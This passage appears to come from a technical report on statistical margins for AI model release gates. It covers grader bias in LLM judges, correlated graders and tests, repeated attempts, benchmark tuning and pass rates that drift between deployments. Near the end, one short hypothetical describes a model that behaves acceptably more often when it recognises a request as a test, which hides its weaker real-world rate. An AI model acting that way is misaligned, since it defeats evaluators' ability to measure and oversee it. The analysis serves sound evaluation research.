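Scores on other benchmarks differ between graders by far more than their standard errors. Zhu, Tieleman and colleagues (2026), in *CyclicJudge*, had five language models grade one another's answers on MindEval, a test of mental health support with a scale of 1 to 5. The average score for Gemini 3 Flash ranged from 3.31 to 4.49 depending on the grader, although no grader's 95% interval was wider than ±0.12. With a release threshold of 3.8 and k = 1.645, a developer would have released the model based on three of the graders' scores and rejected it based on the other two. On MT-Bench, a test of general conversation, differences between graders accounted for more than 94% of the variance of a score from one randomly chosen grader.

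In the most thorough audit of severity, *LLM Judges as Raters*, Sunkavalli (2026) had 12 language models mark 977 Brazilian practice essays on a scale of 0 to 1,000. The models' average marks ranged from 30 points above the human average to 189 points below it. Their correlations with the human marks were all between 0.47 and 0.56, so a developer who chose a grader by correlation would not have noticed these differences in severity. On a second set of essays, in English, the most lenient and most severe of 11 models differed by 15% to 33% of the scale, while two trained people differed by about 1%. After allowing for the wider range expected from 11 graders than from two, Sunkavalli still found that the models' severity varied 8 to 15 times as much as the people's.

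Severity also changed when providers updated their models. Sunkavalli compared five pairs of older and newer versions, and average marks shifted in all five. The largest shift was a drop of 133 points from Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 4.6. A developer who switched graders between two releases could mistake such a shift for a change in the model under test. Keeping the old version may not be possible, since one provider withdrew a grader during the study. Marking the same 20 essays with both versions would usually have revealed four of the five shifts, but the smallest, 19 points, needed about 100 essays.

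Safety grading has a different task and a narrower scale, so the size of these shifts does not carry over. Giving every grader the same written definition of a safe answer may not remove them. Alloula, Licini and colleagues (2026), in *Safety is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not*, tested 13 graders this way and found them unlikely to change their verdicts when the definition differed from the standard they already applied. The bias can also depend on the topic, so a bias measured on one mix of topics may be wrong for another. According to *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026), language models are generally poor at spotting unsafe advice in regulated fields such as finance and better at spotting explicit harms such as violence.

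### Panels of graders

The obvious remedy is to average over several graders. If their biases are independent, a panel of nine reduces τ, the standard deviation of grader bias, to a third of its value for a single grader. With 2,000 items, a 95% pass-rate threshold and a single-grader τ of one percentage point, the false acceptance rate would fall from 24% to 9%.

Language models tend to make the same mistakes, however. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested nine models from seven families on whether one sentence follows from another, with the majority view of 100 people as the correct answer. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.39. The number of independent votes that a panel is worth follows from the same design effect as for clustered items, with graders in place of items:

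9/(1 + 8 × 0.391) = 2.18

Even an unlimited number of similar models would count as only about 2.6 independent votes (1/0.391). The panel's majority vote was right on 72.0% of 1,000 items, whereas independent voters with the same error rates would have been right on about 94%. The best single model scored 71.8%. All nine models were wrong on 51 items, and their unanimous votes were wrong 9% of the time. Weighting the votes by accuracy, or using a standard method that estimates each voter's error rates, closed at most 11% of the gap between the panel and independent voters.

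Kohli's correlation is between errors on individual items, which is not quite the same as a correlation between graders' average biases. If the biases were as strongly correlated as the errors, using nine graders would reduce τ from 1 point to 0.68, and the false acceptance rate with 2,000 items would be 17%.

Asking one model several times helps even less. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (Yang, Hou and Yang, 2026) reports repeated votes from single models on a set of difficult comparisons. For the Qwen3 models, errors in different votes had a correlation of 0.94 to 0.97. The smallest Qwen3 model was right 46.3% of the time with one vote and 48.2% with the majority of five.

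Running a whole panel of graders on every item is expensive, so Zhu, Tieleman and colleagues rotate the graders, giving each an equal share of the items. They show that this cancels the differences in average leniency between panel members and costs no more than using a single grader. With five calls per question on MT-Bench, rotation reduced the variance by about 27% to 40% compared with picking a grader at random for each call. But the method estimates the panel's own average, so if all five graders are too lenient, the estimate will be too lenient as well, and the error can't be detected from their scores.

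### Finding the bias with trusted labels

A score from one grader is the model's true pass rate plus the grader's bias, and a tester can't separate the two from the score alone. A true pass rate of 94% marked one point too generously gives the same score as a true pass rate of 95% marked correctly. Adding graders lets the tester measure how much they differ from one another, but measuring their bias requires some answers whose correct verdict is already known.

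Statistics that need no such labels can mislead. In *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges*, Zhu (2026) used Claude Haiku 4.5 to check 180 short answers against ten-element checklists. Zhu had constructed the answers, so the correct verdicts were known. The grader accepted 10.4% of the missing elements and rejected 0.1% of those present, yet a common measure of internal consistency was almost the same for its verdicts (0.522) as for the correct ones (0.523). If a safety grader had the same error rates, a model with a true pass rate of 95% would score about 95.4%. With a release threshold of 95%, that model would be released about 22% of the time with 2,000 items and 87% with 20,000.

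With trusted labels, a tester can estimate these error rates and correct the score. Let q₁ be the share of acceptable answers that the grader passes and q₀ the share of unacceptable answers that it fails. If the true pass rate is θ, the expected score is

θq₁ + (1 − θ)(1 − q₀)

The first term counts the deserved passes and the second the undeserved ones. Solving for θ gives a correction that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978 for medical tests:

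θ̂ = (p̂ + q₀ − 1)/(q₀ + q₁ − 1)

Suppose a grader passes 99% of acceptable answers but rejects only 70% of unacceptable ones. A model with a true pass rate of 95% will score 95.55% on average, and the correction brings this back to 95%. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) shows that the direction of the bias depends on the true pass rate. On average, this grader scores models too high if their true pass rate is below 96.8% and too low if it is above. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) gives the same correction in terms of the failure rate, for a ceiling on dangerous behaviour.

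A grader that misses most failures can give a very bad model a high pass rate. *Catching One in Five* (2026), a study of graders that monitor AI agents handling transactions, reports that they catch about 20% of failures, counted by type of failure. If a benchmark's grader caught only 20% of unacceptable answers and passed every acceptable one, a model with a true pass rate of 80% would score 96%.

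The correction has its own uncertainty, because the error rates are estimates too. Lee and colleagues give the variance of the corrected pass rate as

[p̂(1 − p̂)/n + (1 − θ̂)²·q₀(1 − q₀)/m₀ + θ̂²·q₁(1 − q₁)/m₁]/(q₀ + q₁ − 1)²

where m₀ and m₁ are the numbers of unacceptable and acceptable answers with trusted labels. In the example, with 2,000 items and 200 labels of each kind, the standard error is 1.2 points, compared with 0.46 for the raw score. With k = 1.645 and a threshold of 95%, the corrected pass rate would have to reach about 97%.

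Adding benchmark items could not reduce this standard error below 1.0 points, because that much comes from the labels. Unlike an unknown bias, the labels' contribution can be calculated and reduced. Most of it comes from the labels for acceptable answers, which are easy to find when a model passes 95% of items. Using 2,000 labels for acceptable answers instead of 200 reduces the labels' contribution from 1.0 points to 0.4. Lee and colleagues recommend a small pilot to decide how to divide the labels.

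Unacceptable answers are harder to collect. People would have to label about 4,000 randomly chosen answers from such a model to find 200. Weaker models fail more often, so a tester may want to reuse labels from them. That is valid only if the grader's error rates depend solely on whether an answer is acceptable, not on which model wrote it.

Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, tested whether a grader's error rates are the same across models, using biology questions from MMLU-Pro. The quantity q₀ + q₁ − 1, which is 1 for a perfect grader and 0 for a useless one, was 0.38 when Mistral Large graded one model's answers and 0.09 when it graded another's. In one comparison, using the same error rates for both models made the better model look significantly worse. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) reports that safety graders validated on one model's answers also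 do worse on other models' answers and under new attacks, in many cases little better than chance.

Small errors in a borrowed rate can undo the correction. If the grader in the example passes all of the new model's acceptable answers, instead of the assumed 99%, the corrected pass rate is 1.4 points too high. A developer who relies on the correction for a release decision should therefore label answers from the model under test.

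Trusted labels also depend on who provides them. Lee and colleagues treat human verdicts as the truth and assume that people have settled any disagreements. Messing's graders disagreed most on borderline refusals, so a developer would first have to write down which answers count as acceptable in those cases.

### Gauge studies in manufacturing

Factories face the same problem with micrometers and the people who use them. Before engineers rely on a Cpk, they can run a gauge study to find out how much of the variation in their measurements comes from the measuring itself. JMP's *About the Gauge R&R Method* (2026) describes the usual design, in which several operators measure each part several times and the parts cover the whole range of sizes. Repeatability is the variation between one operator's repeated measurements of a part, and reproducibility is the variation between the operators' averages.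 NIST's *Gauge R & R studies* adds checks of stability over time, bias, drift and differences between gauges.

Random measurement error makes approval based on Cpk stricter because it widens the measured spread of the parts, which is in the denominator of the index. If the gauge's scatter is half as large as the process's own, a true Cpk of 1.33 will appear as about 1.19. *Measuring process capability* (2006) found that measurement error also made capability look much lower than it was on a related index, so good processes were more likely to fail the test.

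A biased gauge can instead make a process look better than it is. The shafts described earlier had an average size of 10.02 mm, an upper limit of 10.10 mm and a Cpk of 1.33. A gauge that reads 0.01 mm too low would put the average at 10.01 mm and the Cpk at 1.50, which meets the recommended minimum for safety-critical parts in an existing process. Measuring more shafts with the same gauge would only make the engineers more confident in the wrong figure. The margin in Jiang and Yang's rule allows for the limited number of parts measured, but not for a faulty gauge.

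Engineers can detect this bias by measuring a reference part of known size. Answers with trusted labels serve the same purpose for a benchmark. *Can We Trust This Evaluation?* (Ba, Mancenido and Pan, 2026) adapts gauge studies to panels of language-model graders. The method compares graders and changes the conditions, for example by swapping the order of two answers, to estimate which verdicts are least reliable. It needs no labels and helps choose which answers people should check. But of the half of verdicts it rated most reliable, between 6% and 24% were wrong, depending on the benchmark.

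*Judge Reliability Harness* (2026), which presents an open-source tool for testing AI graders, notes that researchers rarely measure a grader's reliability systematically or report it with benchmark results. A basic gauge study for a safety benchmark would use a few hundred answers, from clear refusals to borderline cases, and several graders would mark each answer more than once. People would label the same answers to reveal any bias the graders share, and the developer would have the answers marked again whenever the grader's version changed.

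## Several model versions, repeated attempts and several tests

Developers usually test a model more than once. Training produces checkpoints, which are copies of the weights at different moments, and each later release adds another version, usually tested on the same items. The effect on the margin depends on how the developer uses the scores. Averaging them, comparing them with each other, and testing versions until one passes the threshold lead to different errors.

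### Averaging over checkpoints

Suppose a developer runs the same 400 items on five checkpoints and averages all 2,000 results. At a pass rate of 90%, treating the results as independent gives a standard error of 0.67 points. But averaging over checkpoints, like averaging over reruns, does not reduce the error from the choice of items. If every checkpoint always passes 300 of the items and passes each of the other 100 with a probability of 60%, the true standard deviation over fresh sets of items is 1.02 points. A margin of 1.645 times the 0.67-point standard error then gives a false acceptance rate of 14%.

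The 400 results from each checkpoint also form a cluster because they share a set of weights. To draw conclusions about the training recipe, a developer would have to cluster by checkpoint, and five clusters are too few for a reliable standard error.

However, a release decision concerns one checkpoint. If the five have true pass rates of 87%, 89%, 91%, 92% and 93%, their average is 90.4%, which is above a 90% threshold even though two of them fall below it. A wider margin around the average would not help, because it allows for error in the average but not for the difference between the average and the pass rate of the checkpoint to be released.

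### Comparing versions on the same items

If the 400 items happen to be a point easier than others of their kind, every version will score about a point too high. Subtracting one version's score from another's removes most of this shared error. For two scores A and B,

Var(A − B) = Var(A) + Var(B) − 2·Cov(A, B)

The covariance measures how much the two scores rise and fall together from one set of items to the next. If each score has a standard deviation of 1.5 points and the versions answer separate sets of items, the difference between the scores has a standard deviation of 2.1 points. If the versions answer the same items, that standard deviation falls to 1.5 points when the correlation between the scores is 0.5, and to 0.95 points when it is 0.8.

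A release threshold is a fixed number, so its covariance with any score is zero and Var(A − p0) equals Var(A). Testing ten successive versions on the same items therefore carries the same item-selection error into all ten decisions. If the items are too easy, they raise every version's score, and the scores of earlier versions do not reveal the problem.

Wang measured paired errors for more than 100,000 pairs of models. On most benchmarks, the standard error of the difference between two models was about the same as the standard error of one model's score. By the formula above, this implies a correlation of roughly 0.5.

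The gain can be much larger if the tester also averages several answers to each item. For two models that solve about half of the 164 programming problems in HumanEval, Wang estimates the smallest difference that would be significant at the 5% level.

| Method | Smallest significant difference |
|---|---|
| Separate standard errors, one answer per item | 11 points |
| Separate standard errors, averaged answers | 8 points |
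| Paired comparison, one answer per item | 8 points |
| Paired comparison, averaged answers | 2 to 4 points |

Averaging reduces the scatter in the models' answers, which remains after pairing has removed the difficulty they share. In most of Wang's comparisons, this scatter was the larger source of the remaining error. On MATH500, a set of mathematics problems, the part of the standard error due to the choice of items was typically less than half the part due to changing answers. It was about a sixth as large for two training runs that started from the same checkpoint and were tested on the 500 software repairs of SWE-bench Verified. The difference between those runs was 1.7 standard errors with one answer per item, and 3.5 after Wang averaged each run over five consecutive checkpoints. Averaging across checkpoints made sense there because Wang wanted to compare two ways of training.

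All of these measurements come from benchmarks that score whether answers are correct, and refusals of dangerous requests may behave differently. Wang also did not adjust for clusters of items.

### Gates that compare a candidate with a baseline

Some release rules depend on whether a new version is worse than the current one, rather than on an absolute threshold. *AGO AI Quality Gate* (Zeloni, Lo Conte and colleagues, 2026) describes such a gate, which an Italian consulting firm uses for systems that answer questions from a company's documents. The gate calculates the probability that the new version's pass rate is more than 3 points below the current version's. In its stricter setting, it promotes the new version if this probability is under 40%, blocks it at 80% or more, and sends the cases in between to a person.

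Zeloni and colleagues simulated 1,000 comparisons at each of several test sizes, with candidates that were 5 points worse than the baseline, equal to it or 5 points better. They also tried a naive rule that promotes any candidate scoring no more than 3 points below the baseline.

| Items per run | Worse candidate promoted, naive rule | Worse candidate promoted, AGO | Equal candidate promoted, AGO | Better candidate promoted, AGO |
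|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 41.8% | 33.0% | 51.4% | 71.5% |
| 50 | 38.1% | 34.5% | 60.7% | 85.1% |
| 100 | 38.4% | 29.9% | 70.0% | 95.9% |
| 200 | 29.3% | 22.2% | 76.2% | 99.4% |

Across all sizes, the gate promoted between 22.2% and 35.1% of the worse candidates. These rates are high because of the 40% limit, which under Jiang and Yang's rule corresponds to a margin of only 0.25 standard errors, or to treating a false acceptance as 1.5 times as bad as a false rejection. With 200 items and k = 1.645, a worse candidate would pass only about 1% of the time, but a candidate as good as the baseline would pass only 22% of the time. The test is too small to tell a drop of 5 points from a tolerated drop of 3, since the standard error of the difference is about 3.6 points.

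Pairing would help here, but the gate treats the two runs as independent even when they share items. If their scores had a correlation of 0.5, a paired rule with k = 1.645 would promote 35% of the equal candidates instead of 22%. Zeloni and colleagues defend the simplification as cautious because it overstates the error and pushes doubtful cases towards review or blocking. It does lead to more reviews, but it makes outright blocking rarer because an overstated error moves the calculated probability towards one half.

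A gate can also put the burden of proof on the wrong side, as with dangerous-capability ceilings. In *Certifying Model Upgrades with Slice-Wise Non-Regression and Incumbent Fallback*, Zhang, Wu and Qian (2026) simulated an upgrade that was slightly too harmful on one of 32 groups of test cases. A rule that blocks an upgrade only if some group shows significant harm approved it in 99.7% of trials. A rule that requires evidence of acceptable performance on every group approved it in 2.6%.

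Even when each comparison is correct, the pass rate can decline slowly over several releases. If each release may be 3 points worse than the one before, five releases can lower the pass rate by 15 points. Statisticians who study updates to medical software call this bio-creep, a term that *Learning how to approve updates to machine learning algorithms in non-stationary settings* (2020) traces to earlier medical work. In the simulations of *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device* (2019), bio-creep occurred regularly under approval policies that did not control the error rate. Zhang and colleagues mention the option of comparing every candidate with the same fixed reference model, which would stop the drift and keep the advantage of pairing.

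### Several attempts at one threshold

A developer whose model misses the threshold will normally change the model and test again. If each of five versions is exactly at the threshold and has an independent 5% chance of release, the chance that at least one is released is 1 − 0.95⁵, or 23%. Sun, Zeng and Wang (2026), in *Lifetime-valid decisions by continually evolving AI analysts*, give the general formula, 1 − (1 − η)^G for G attempts that each pass with probability η. With η at 5%, the chance is 40% for ten attempts and 64% for twenty.

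Attempts on the same items are correlated, which lowers the chance that at least one passes. For five attempts with normally distributed scores, that chance is 23% if the attempts are independent, 17% if the correlation between scores is 0.5, 12% if it is 0.8, and 5% if the scores always agree. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* shows the same effect. Six comparisons among four equally good models produced at least one false finding in 19.2% of simulations, whereas six independent comparisons would have done so in 26.5%.

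Five attempts produce 0.25 false acceptances on average, however correlated their results are. When the attempts share test items, false acceptances occur in clusters, because an unusually easy benchmark lets several inadequate versions through and a harder one lets none through.

Choosing the best of several versions also inflates its score. If five equally good checkpoints each have a standard error of 1.5 points and their errors are independent, the highest score will be about 1.7 points too high on average. If the errors have a correlation of 0.5, the excess is 1.2 points.

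The simplest protection is to divide the tolerated error among the attempts. A developer who plans five attempts can allow 1% for each, which raises k from 1.645 to 2.326 and keeps the total error at or below 5% however the attempts are correlated. Zhang and colleagues tested this with 100 candidates that were all slightly too harmful. Checking each at 5% led to a harmful release in 97.5% of trials, and dividing the 5% by 100 reduced this to 3.0%. The developer can also choose a candidate on one set of items and test only that candidate on a second, independent set at the full 5%.

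If the number of attempts isn't known in advance, the allowance can shrink with each one. Sun and colleagues make it proportional to 1/r² for the r-th attempt, so the total stays finite however many attempts there are. With a total of 5%, the allowance is 3.0% for the first attempt and 0.12% for the fifth, which would need a margin of about three standard errors. Their guarantee also requires new test data for each attempt.

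### Tuning on the benchmark between attempts

These corrections assume that the benchmark's results did not influence the versions under test, but in practice developers read the failures and fix them. *Automated Self-Testing as a Quality Gate* (2026) records 38 runs of a release gate on successive builds of an application. The gate rejected the first two builds, which both scored 50% on its measure of evidence, and accepted the third, which scored 100%. Each suite had 59 tests. A jump that large is unlikely to be luck, but it could come from a general fix or from one that works only on those 59 tests, and rerunning them cannot show which.

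Sun and colleagues describe the worst case, a version that behaves correctly on every stored test case and wrongly on everything else. It would pass whatever multiple of the standard error was used as the margin. In a less contrived experiment, they had Claude Sonnet 5.5 make ten rounds of changes to an AI system that judges whether two drug products are equivalent. The system was supposed to keep false claims of equivalence to 5%, but a fixed benchmark let a version above that limit into use in 4 of 20 runs. In a second experiment, on decisions to launch new features in a shopping application, a fixed benchmark let no harmful changes through. The benchmark covered the situations where harmful changes showed up in the second experiment, but not in the first.

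Agents that improve themselves reuse a benchmark heavily. *Which Self-Improvements Should We Trust?* (2026) reports that up to 20.7% of the changes existing methods accepted were not real improvements. A method that controls the error over the whole process reduced this to zero, with almost no loss in final performance.

Ordinary tuning by people seems to do less damage. Fregonara, Viering and van Gemert (2026), in *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set*, trained 36,000 small models and compared the results of choosing training settings on the test set and on separate data. Choosing on the test set raised scores significantly, but usually by less than other sources of chance variation, and rankings barely changed when every model had the same advantage. This is somewhat reassuring for comparing models but helps little with a release threshold, because if every score is a point too high,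 the release decision can be wrong even when the ranking is right.

The same reservation applies to studies that rebuilt old image benchmarks with new items. Fregonara and colleagues cite accuracy drops of 3% to 15% on one benchmark and 11% to 14% on another, although the models' ranking did not change. The researchers attributed most of the drop to differences between the old and new items, and little to overfitting. Whatever the cause, a model that met an absolute threshold on the old items could have missed it on the new ones.

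Deliberate exploitation is more effective. In *How Reusable Are Benchmarks with Richer Feedback?*, Allouah and Duchi (2026) attacked four language model benchmarks by submitting thousands of random mixtures of two existing models, then used the feedback to build a final mixture. They recorded the largest gap between the best score on the reused items and the score on held-out items. The 90th percentile of this gap averaged 4.1 points when the benchmark reported only new overall records. It averaged 8.4 points when the benchmark released task-by-task results for every submission that no earlier submission had beaten on every task. A safety benchmark that reports each category of harm separately gives developers this richer kind of feedback. Allouah and Duchi leave open how often the problem arises in ordinary development.

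Training data can have the same effect without any tuning. According to *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026), some base models (models not yet trained further for particular uses) can reproduce complete test questions and reference answers from 20 benchmarks. Giving no credit for the leaked questions lowered some models' scores substantially and changed their ranking. Unlike an easy set of items, which favours every model about equally, leaks favour some models more than others, so a paired comparison does not remove their effect.

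### How many released models are bad?

A false acceptance rate of 5% describes what happens to inadequate models. To find out what share of released models are inadequate, one also needs to know how many good and bad candidates there were. If s is the share of good candidates that the rule releases and f is the share of bad ones, then

share of released models that are good = n_good·s/(n_good·s + n_bad·f)

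Suppose a rule releases 90% of good candidates, and all the bad ones are just below the threshold. The next table shows the share of released models that are bad when the rule releases 5% of bad candidates, as intended, and when it releases 21% of them because the reported standard error is half its proper size.

| Bad candidates in the pool | Bad releases, f = 5% | Bad releases, f = 21% |
|---|---|---|
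| 10% | 0.6% | 3% |
| 50% | 5% | 19% |
| 90% | 33% | 68% |
| 99% | 85% | 96% |

If nine candidates in ten are inadequate, a third of all releases are mistakes, even though the rule works as designed. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge the same limitation in their own guarantee, which limits how often the whole procedure releases a harmful model but not the share of released models that are harmful.

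A 5% risk can be read as a false acceptance rate or as the probability that a particular model is inadequate. The two agree only under Jiang and Yang's assumption of a flat prior, in which every true value is equally plausible before the test. With a threshold of 90% and a standard error of 1.5 points, a model just clears the margin at 92.5%. If the true pass rates of the developer's candidates are spread around 88% with a standard deviation of 2 points, the probability that this model is inadequate is 24%. If they are centered on 94% with the same spread, it is 0.6%. A developer who sets k from a cost ratio therefore needs some record of how earlier candidates turned out, or has to accept that the 5% is only the rule's false acceptance rate.

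### Pollanen's gate of correlated tests

Many developers require a model to pass a suite of tests. In *The Price of Correlated Tests*, Pollanen (2026) calculates how much protection this gives when the tests tend to make the same mistakes. Each test passes or fails the whole model, and all the tests are imperfect measures of the same underlying requirement. In the main example, a bad model passes each test 30% of the time and a good one fails it 5% of the time. The pool contains 1,000 bad models and 10 good ones.

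The model gives candidate i a hidden score on test j,

S_ij = √c·θ_i + √(1 − c)·ε_ij

where θ_i and ε_ij are independent standard normal variables. The candidate passes if its score exceeds a cut-off that produces the stated error rates. The term θ_i is the latent factor. It is the same for all tests, and for a bad model it represents how well the flaw escapes the suite as a whole. The other term is luck on a single test. The latent correlation c is the correlation between a candidate's hidden scores on two tests, among candidates of the same quality. It is larger than the correlation between the pass/fail results themselves.

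Pollanen measures success by precision, the share of good models among those that pass the gate, given by the formula above. With eight independent tests, a bad model passes all of them with probability 0.3⁸, so an average of 0.07 of the 1,000 bad candidates get through. A good model passes all eight with probability 0.95⁸, or 66%, so an average of 6.6 of the 10 good candidates get through, and the precision is 99%. The next table gives the number of tests needed for the same precision when the tests are correlated and a model must pass every one.

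| Latent correlation | Tests needed for 99% precision | Good candidates kept |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8 | 66% |
| 0.1 | 13 | 56% |
| 0.3 | 74 | 30% |
| 0.5 | 5,182 | 10% |

If several correlated tests have missed a flaw, the next one will probably miss it too, so each extra test rejects few of the remaining bad models while still rejecting some good ones. Correlation therefore makes a false release more likely when the model has to pass every test in a suite, but less likely when one pass out of five attempts is enough.

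In a second example, a team has 500 checkpoints, of which 10 are good, and each must pass 12 tests. The team assumes a latent correlation of 0.2, which gives a precision of 0.937 and clears an average of 0.4 bad checkpoints. If the correlation is really 0.4, the precision is 0.616 and an average of 4.3 bad checkpoints are cleared. If the assumption is correct but the team requires only 11 of the 12 passes, the precision falls less, to 0.792. These precision figures do not account for choosing one winner from the cleared checkpoints.

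These figures come from a model with chosen error rates, and Pollanen did not measure a real test suite. The model also assumes that every test has the same error rates and that one factor explains all the correlation, whereas real tests may share several weaknesses in different combinations. The direction of the effect is more credible than exact figures such as 5,182.

The results also do not apply to tests of separate requirements, such as one for biological weapons and one for hacking. Zhang and colleagues show that if a model must meet both, testing each at 5% keeps the chance of releasing a model that violates either one at or below 5%, whatever the correlation between the tests. Adding requirements makes it harder for a good model to pass, but k can stay the same.

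To use the model, a team would have to estimate the correlation separately among good and bad candidates. A table of benchmark scores is not enough, because differences in overall quality make tests look correlated even if their errors are unrelated. Pollanen also gives a method that needs no model of the correlation and instead counts how many known bad candidates clear the gate. In the main example, a team would need about 221,000 bad candidates with no false clearances to certify 99% precision for a gate chosen from a shortlist of 20 that keeps at least 30% of good candidates. Checkpoints from one training run are too similar to count as independent observations, so 500 checkpoints provide far fewer than 500 independent observations.

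## When the true pass rate changes from run to run

The same model version may have different true pass rates in different runs, because developers serve the same weights through different software, with different tools and instructions, and often change these after release. The margin rule assumes that scores scatter around one true pass rate. If that rate changes between runs, the scores have a second source of variation, which the ordinary standard error leaves out.

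### Random answers and a moving rate

Suppose a tester runs the same n items several times. If p_i is the model's probability of passing item i during a run, and ω is the standard deviation of the true pass rate between runs, then

Var(run score) = ω² + (1/n²) Σ p_i(1 − p_i)

The last term comes from randomness in the model's answers, and it can't exceed p̄(1 − p̄)/n, the square of the simple standard error. So if the run scores vary by clearly more than the simple standard error, the true pass rate has probably changed between runs. If they vary by less, this randomness is enough to explain the variation.

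By this test, some well-known results show no sign that the true pass rate changed between runs. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) ran coding agents ten times each on the 500 software repairs of SWE-bench Verified, using twelve combinations of model, temperature and scaffold (the program that gives a model its tools and carries out its actions). The run scores had standard deviations of 0.7 to 1.8 points. DeepSWE-preview, for example, averaged 31.4% on one scaffold with a standard deviation of 1.0 points, while the simple standard error at that pass rate is 2.1 points. A fixed pass rate with random answers would produce the same scatter. Single runs of the same agent still differed by up to 6 points, so Bjarnason and colleagues are right to warn against comparing agents on one run each.

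A tester can also estimate the random part directly. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, gave 15 models each task five times and measured consistency, C, as the average of (2p_i − 1)² over the tasks, where p_i is the pass rate on task i. C is 1 if every task always has the same result and 0 if every result is a coin flip. Since (2p − 1)² equals 1 − 4p(1 − p), independent randomness in the answers should give run scores on n items a standard deviation of √((1 − C)/(4n)). With C = 0.9 and 500 items, that is 0.7 points. A much larger spread would mean that something had moved many items together.

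Rabanser and colleagues found only modest consistency in all 15 models, although they set the temperature to zero wherever they could. A model can be inconsistent on single tasks and still have a steady total, because the random changes mostly cancel. In *AgentLens* (2026), a test of coding agents, one model had mixed results on 16 of 32 scenarios, passing in some of five identical runs and failing in others. Its overall score, on a scale of 0 to 100, still had a standard deviation of only 0.94.

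### What moves the rate

Much larger differences appear when the conditions change. Pape, Evertz and Schönherr (2026), in *The Silent Hyperparameter*, kept the weights, prompts and hardware the same and changed only the inference engine, the software that runs the model. On a set of mathematics problems, DeepSeek R1 Distill Qwen 7B scored 61.9% with the engine Ollama and 78.5% with the reference software. Much of the gap came from two of Ollama's default settings, a penalty on repeated tokens and an extra token at the start of the prompt. The same model's vulnerability to jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around its safety training, varied by 8.9 points between engines.

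Pape and colleagues ran each combination twelve times at a temperature of zero, and this model's score on the mathematics problems did not vary between runs on the same engine. A tester who repeated the benchmark on one engine would therefore have measured no scatter, and a margin based on it would have been zero.

Other technical changes matter less. *Dating the Model* (2026) tested Llama 3.1 8B on the knowledge benchmark MMLU and reports the standard deviation of its accuracy as a percentage of the average. This was 0.48% across three types of graphics processor, 0.52% across levels of numerical precision, 0.61% across batch sizes, and 0.78% when only the date in the model's instructions changed. For an average score of 70%, these standard deviations are 0.3 to 0.5 percentage points.

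Providers also change models already in service. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) reports hourly checks of 189 endpoints, each of which is one provider's online access point for one model. The checks found 37 suspected changes that the providers had not announced, a rate of nearly one per endpoint per year. All but three affected models with public weights, which users might expect to stay the same. The method cannot distinguish new weights from new hardware, and it does not measure the effect on a safety score.

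Outsiders can rarely check whether a published score still applies. In *Silent Updates*, Abraham and Bucknall (2026) examined nine model providers and found that none published enough information to confirm that the model in service was the one the provider had evaluated. DeepSeek served several successive model versions under the name "deepseek-chat". A provider can also change the system prompt, safety filters or request routing without changing the weights.

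An agent's score also depends on the computing environment it runs in. In Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals*, the same Claude model scored 6 points higher on Terminal-Bench 2.0 with unlimited computing resources than under strict limits. On 227 SWE-bench problems, five times as much memory raised the score by 1.5 points. Anthropic's engineers also noticed that scores varied with the time of day, perhaps because the model responds more slowly when traffic is heavy, but they did not measure this.

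The effort a tester puts into drawing out a capability can matter more than any of this. In Bjarnason and colleagues' experiments, the model Devstral-2 solved 63.5% of the tasks with one scaffold and 34.9% with another. Raising the temperature from 0 to 1 increased DeepSWE-preview's pass rate from 20.4% to 31.4%. With its other scaffold, DeepSWE-preview solved 34.4% of tasks in one attempt and 52.9% with five. If the tasks tested a dangerous capability and the highest pass rate allowed for release were 40%, the model would be under the limit with one attempt and over it with five.

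A model may also behave differently when it identifies a request as a test. Suppose it handles 98% of requests acceptably when it does so, and 88% otherwise. If it always identifies the benchmark as a test, its scores will centre on 98%, and the variation between runs will not reveal the 88% rate. The study described earlier, of refusals on prompts that look like tests, was too small to estimate such a gap reliably.

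### Stability, Cpk and Ppk

Cpk predicts future parts only if the process is stable, so factories check that it is stable before calculating Cpk. If a cutting tool is wearing down, for example, the average size of last week's shafts is a poor guide to next week's.

Engineers check stability with a control chart. They might measure five shafts every hour, plot each hour's average, and draw limits three standard errors above and below the overall average, using the variation within each hour to calculate the standard error. For shafts averaging 10.02 mm, with a standard deviation of 0.02 mm within each hour, the limits are 10.02 ± 0.027 mm. If the process is stable, only about one hourly average in 370 falls outside them. When one does, or when many in a row fall on the same side of the centre, the engineers look for a cause and remove it before they compute Cpk.

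In the usual convention, Cpk uses the short-term standard deviation within groups, and a related index, Ppk, uses the same formula with the overall standard deviation of all the parts. Suppose the mean shaft size also varies from hour to hour with a standard deviation of 0.02 mm. The overall standard deviation is then √(0.02² + 0.02²), or 0.028 mm. With an upper limit of 10.10 mm, Cpk is 1.33 and Ppk is 0.94. If sizes are normally distributed, Cpk implies about 32 oversized shafts per million, but the factory makes about 2,300.

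Ppk describes the parts made during the study, including the effects of any wandering, and predicts future parts only if the wandering continues in the same way. Not everyone uses the names strictly. Jiang and Yang follow a common industrial practice and calculate what they call Cpk for their 880 dimensions from the overall standard deviation.

A benchmark run corresponds to an hourly group, and each item corresponds to a part. The simple standard error measures only the variation within a run, so a margin based on it has the same weakness as a Cpk calculated without a control chart.

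### Three meanings of the true pass rate

When the rate moves, a developer has to decide which rate must meet the release threshold.

| Target | Definition | Release question |
|---|---|---|
| Long-run mean | The average rate over all conditions of use, weighted by how common each one is | How many unacceptable answers will the model give in total? |
| Rate in the next run | The rate during one future period, or in one future installation | Will next month's service, or this customer's system, meet the threshold? |
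| Worst rate | The lowest rate under any condition in a stated range | Can someone who controls the conditions push the model below the threshold? |

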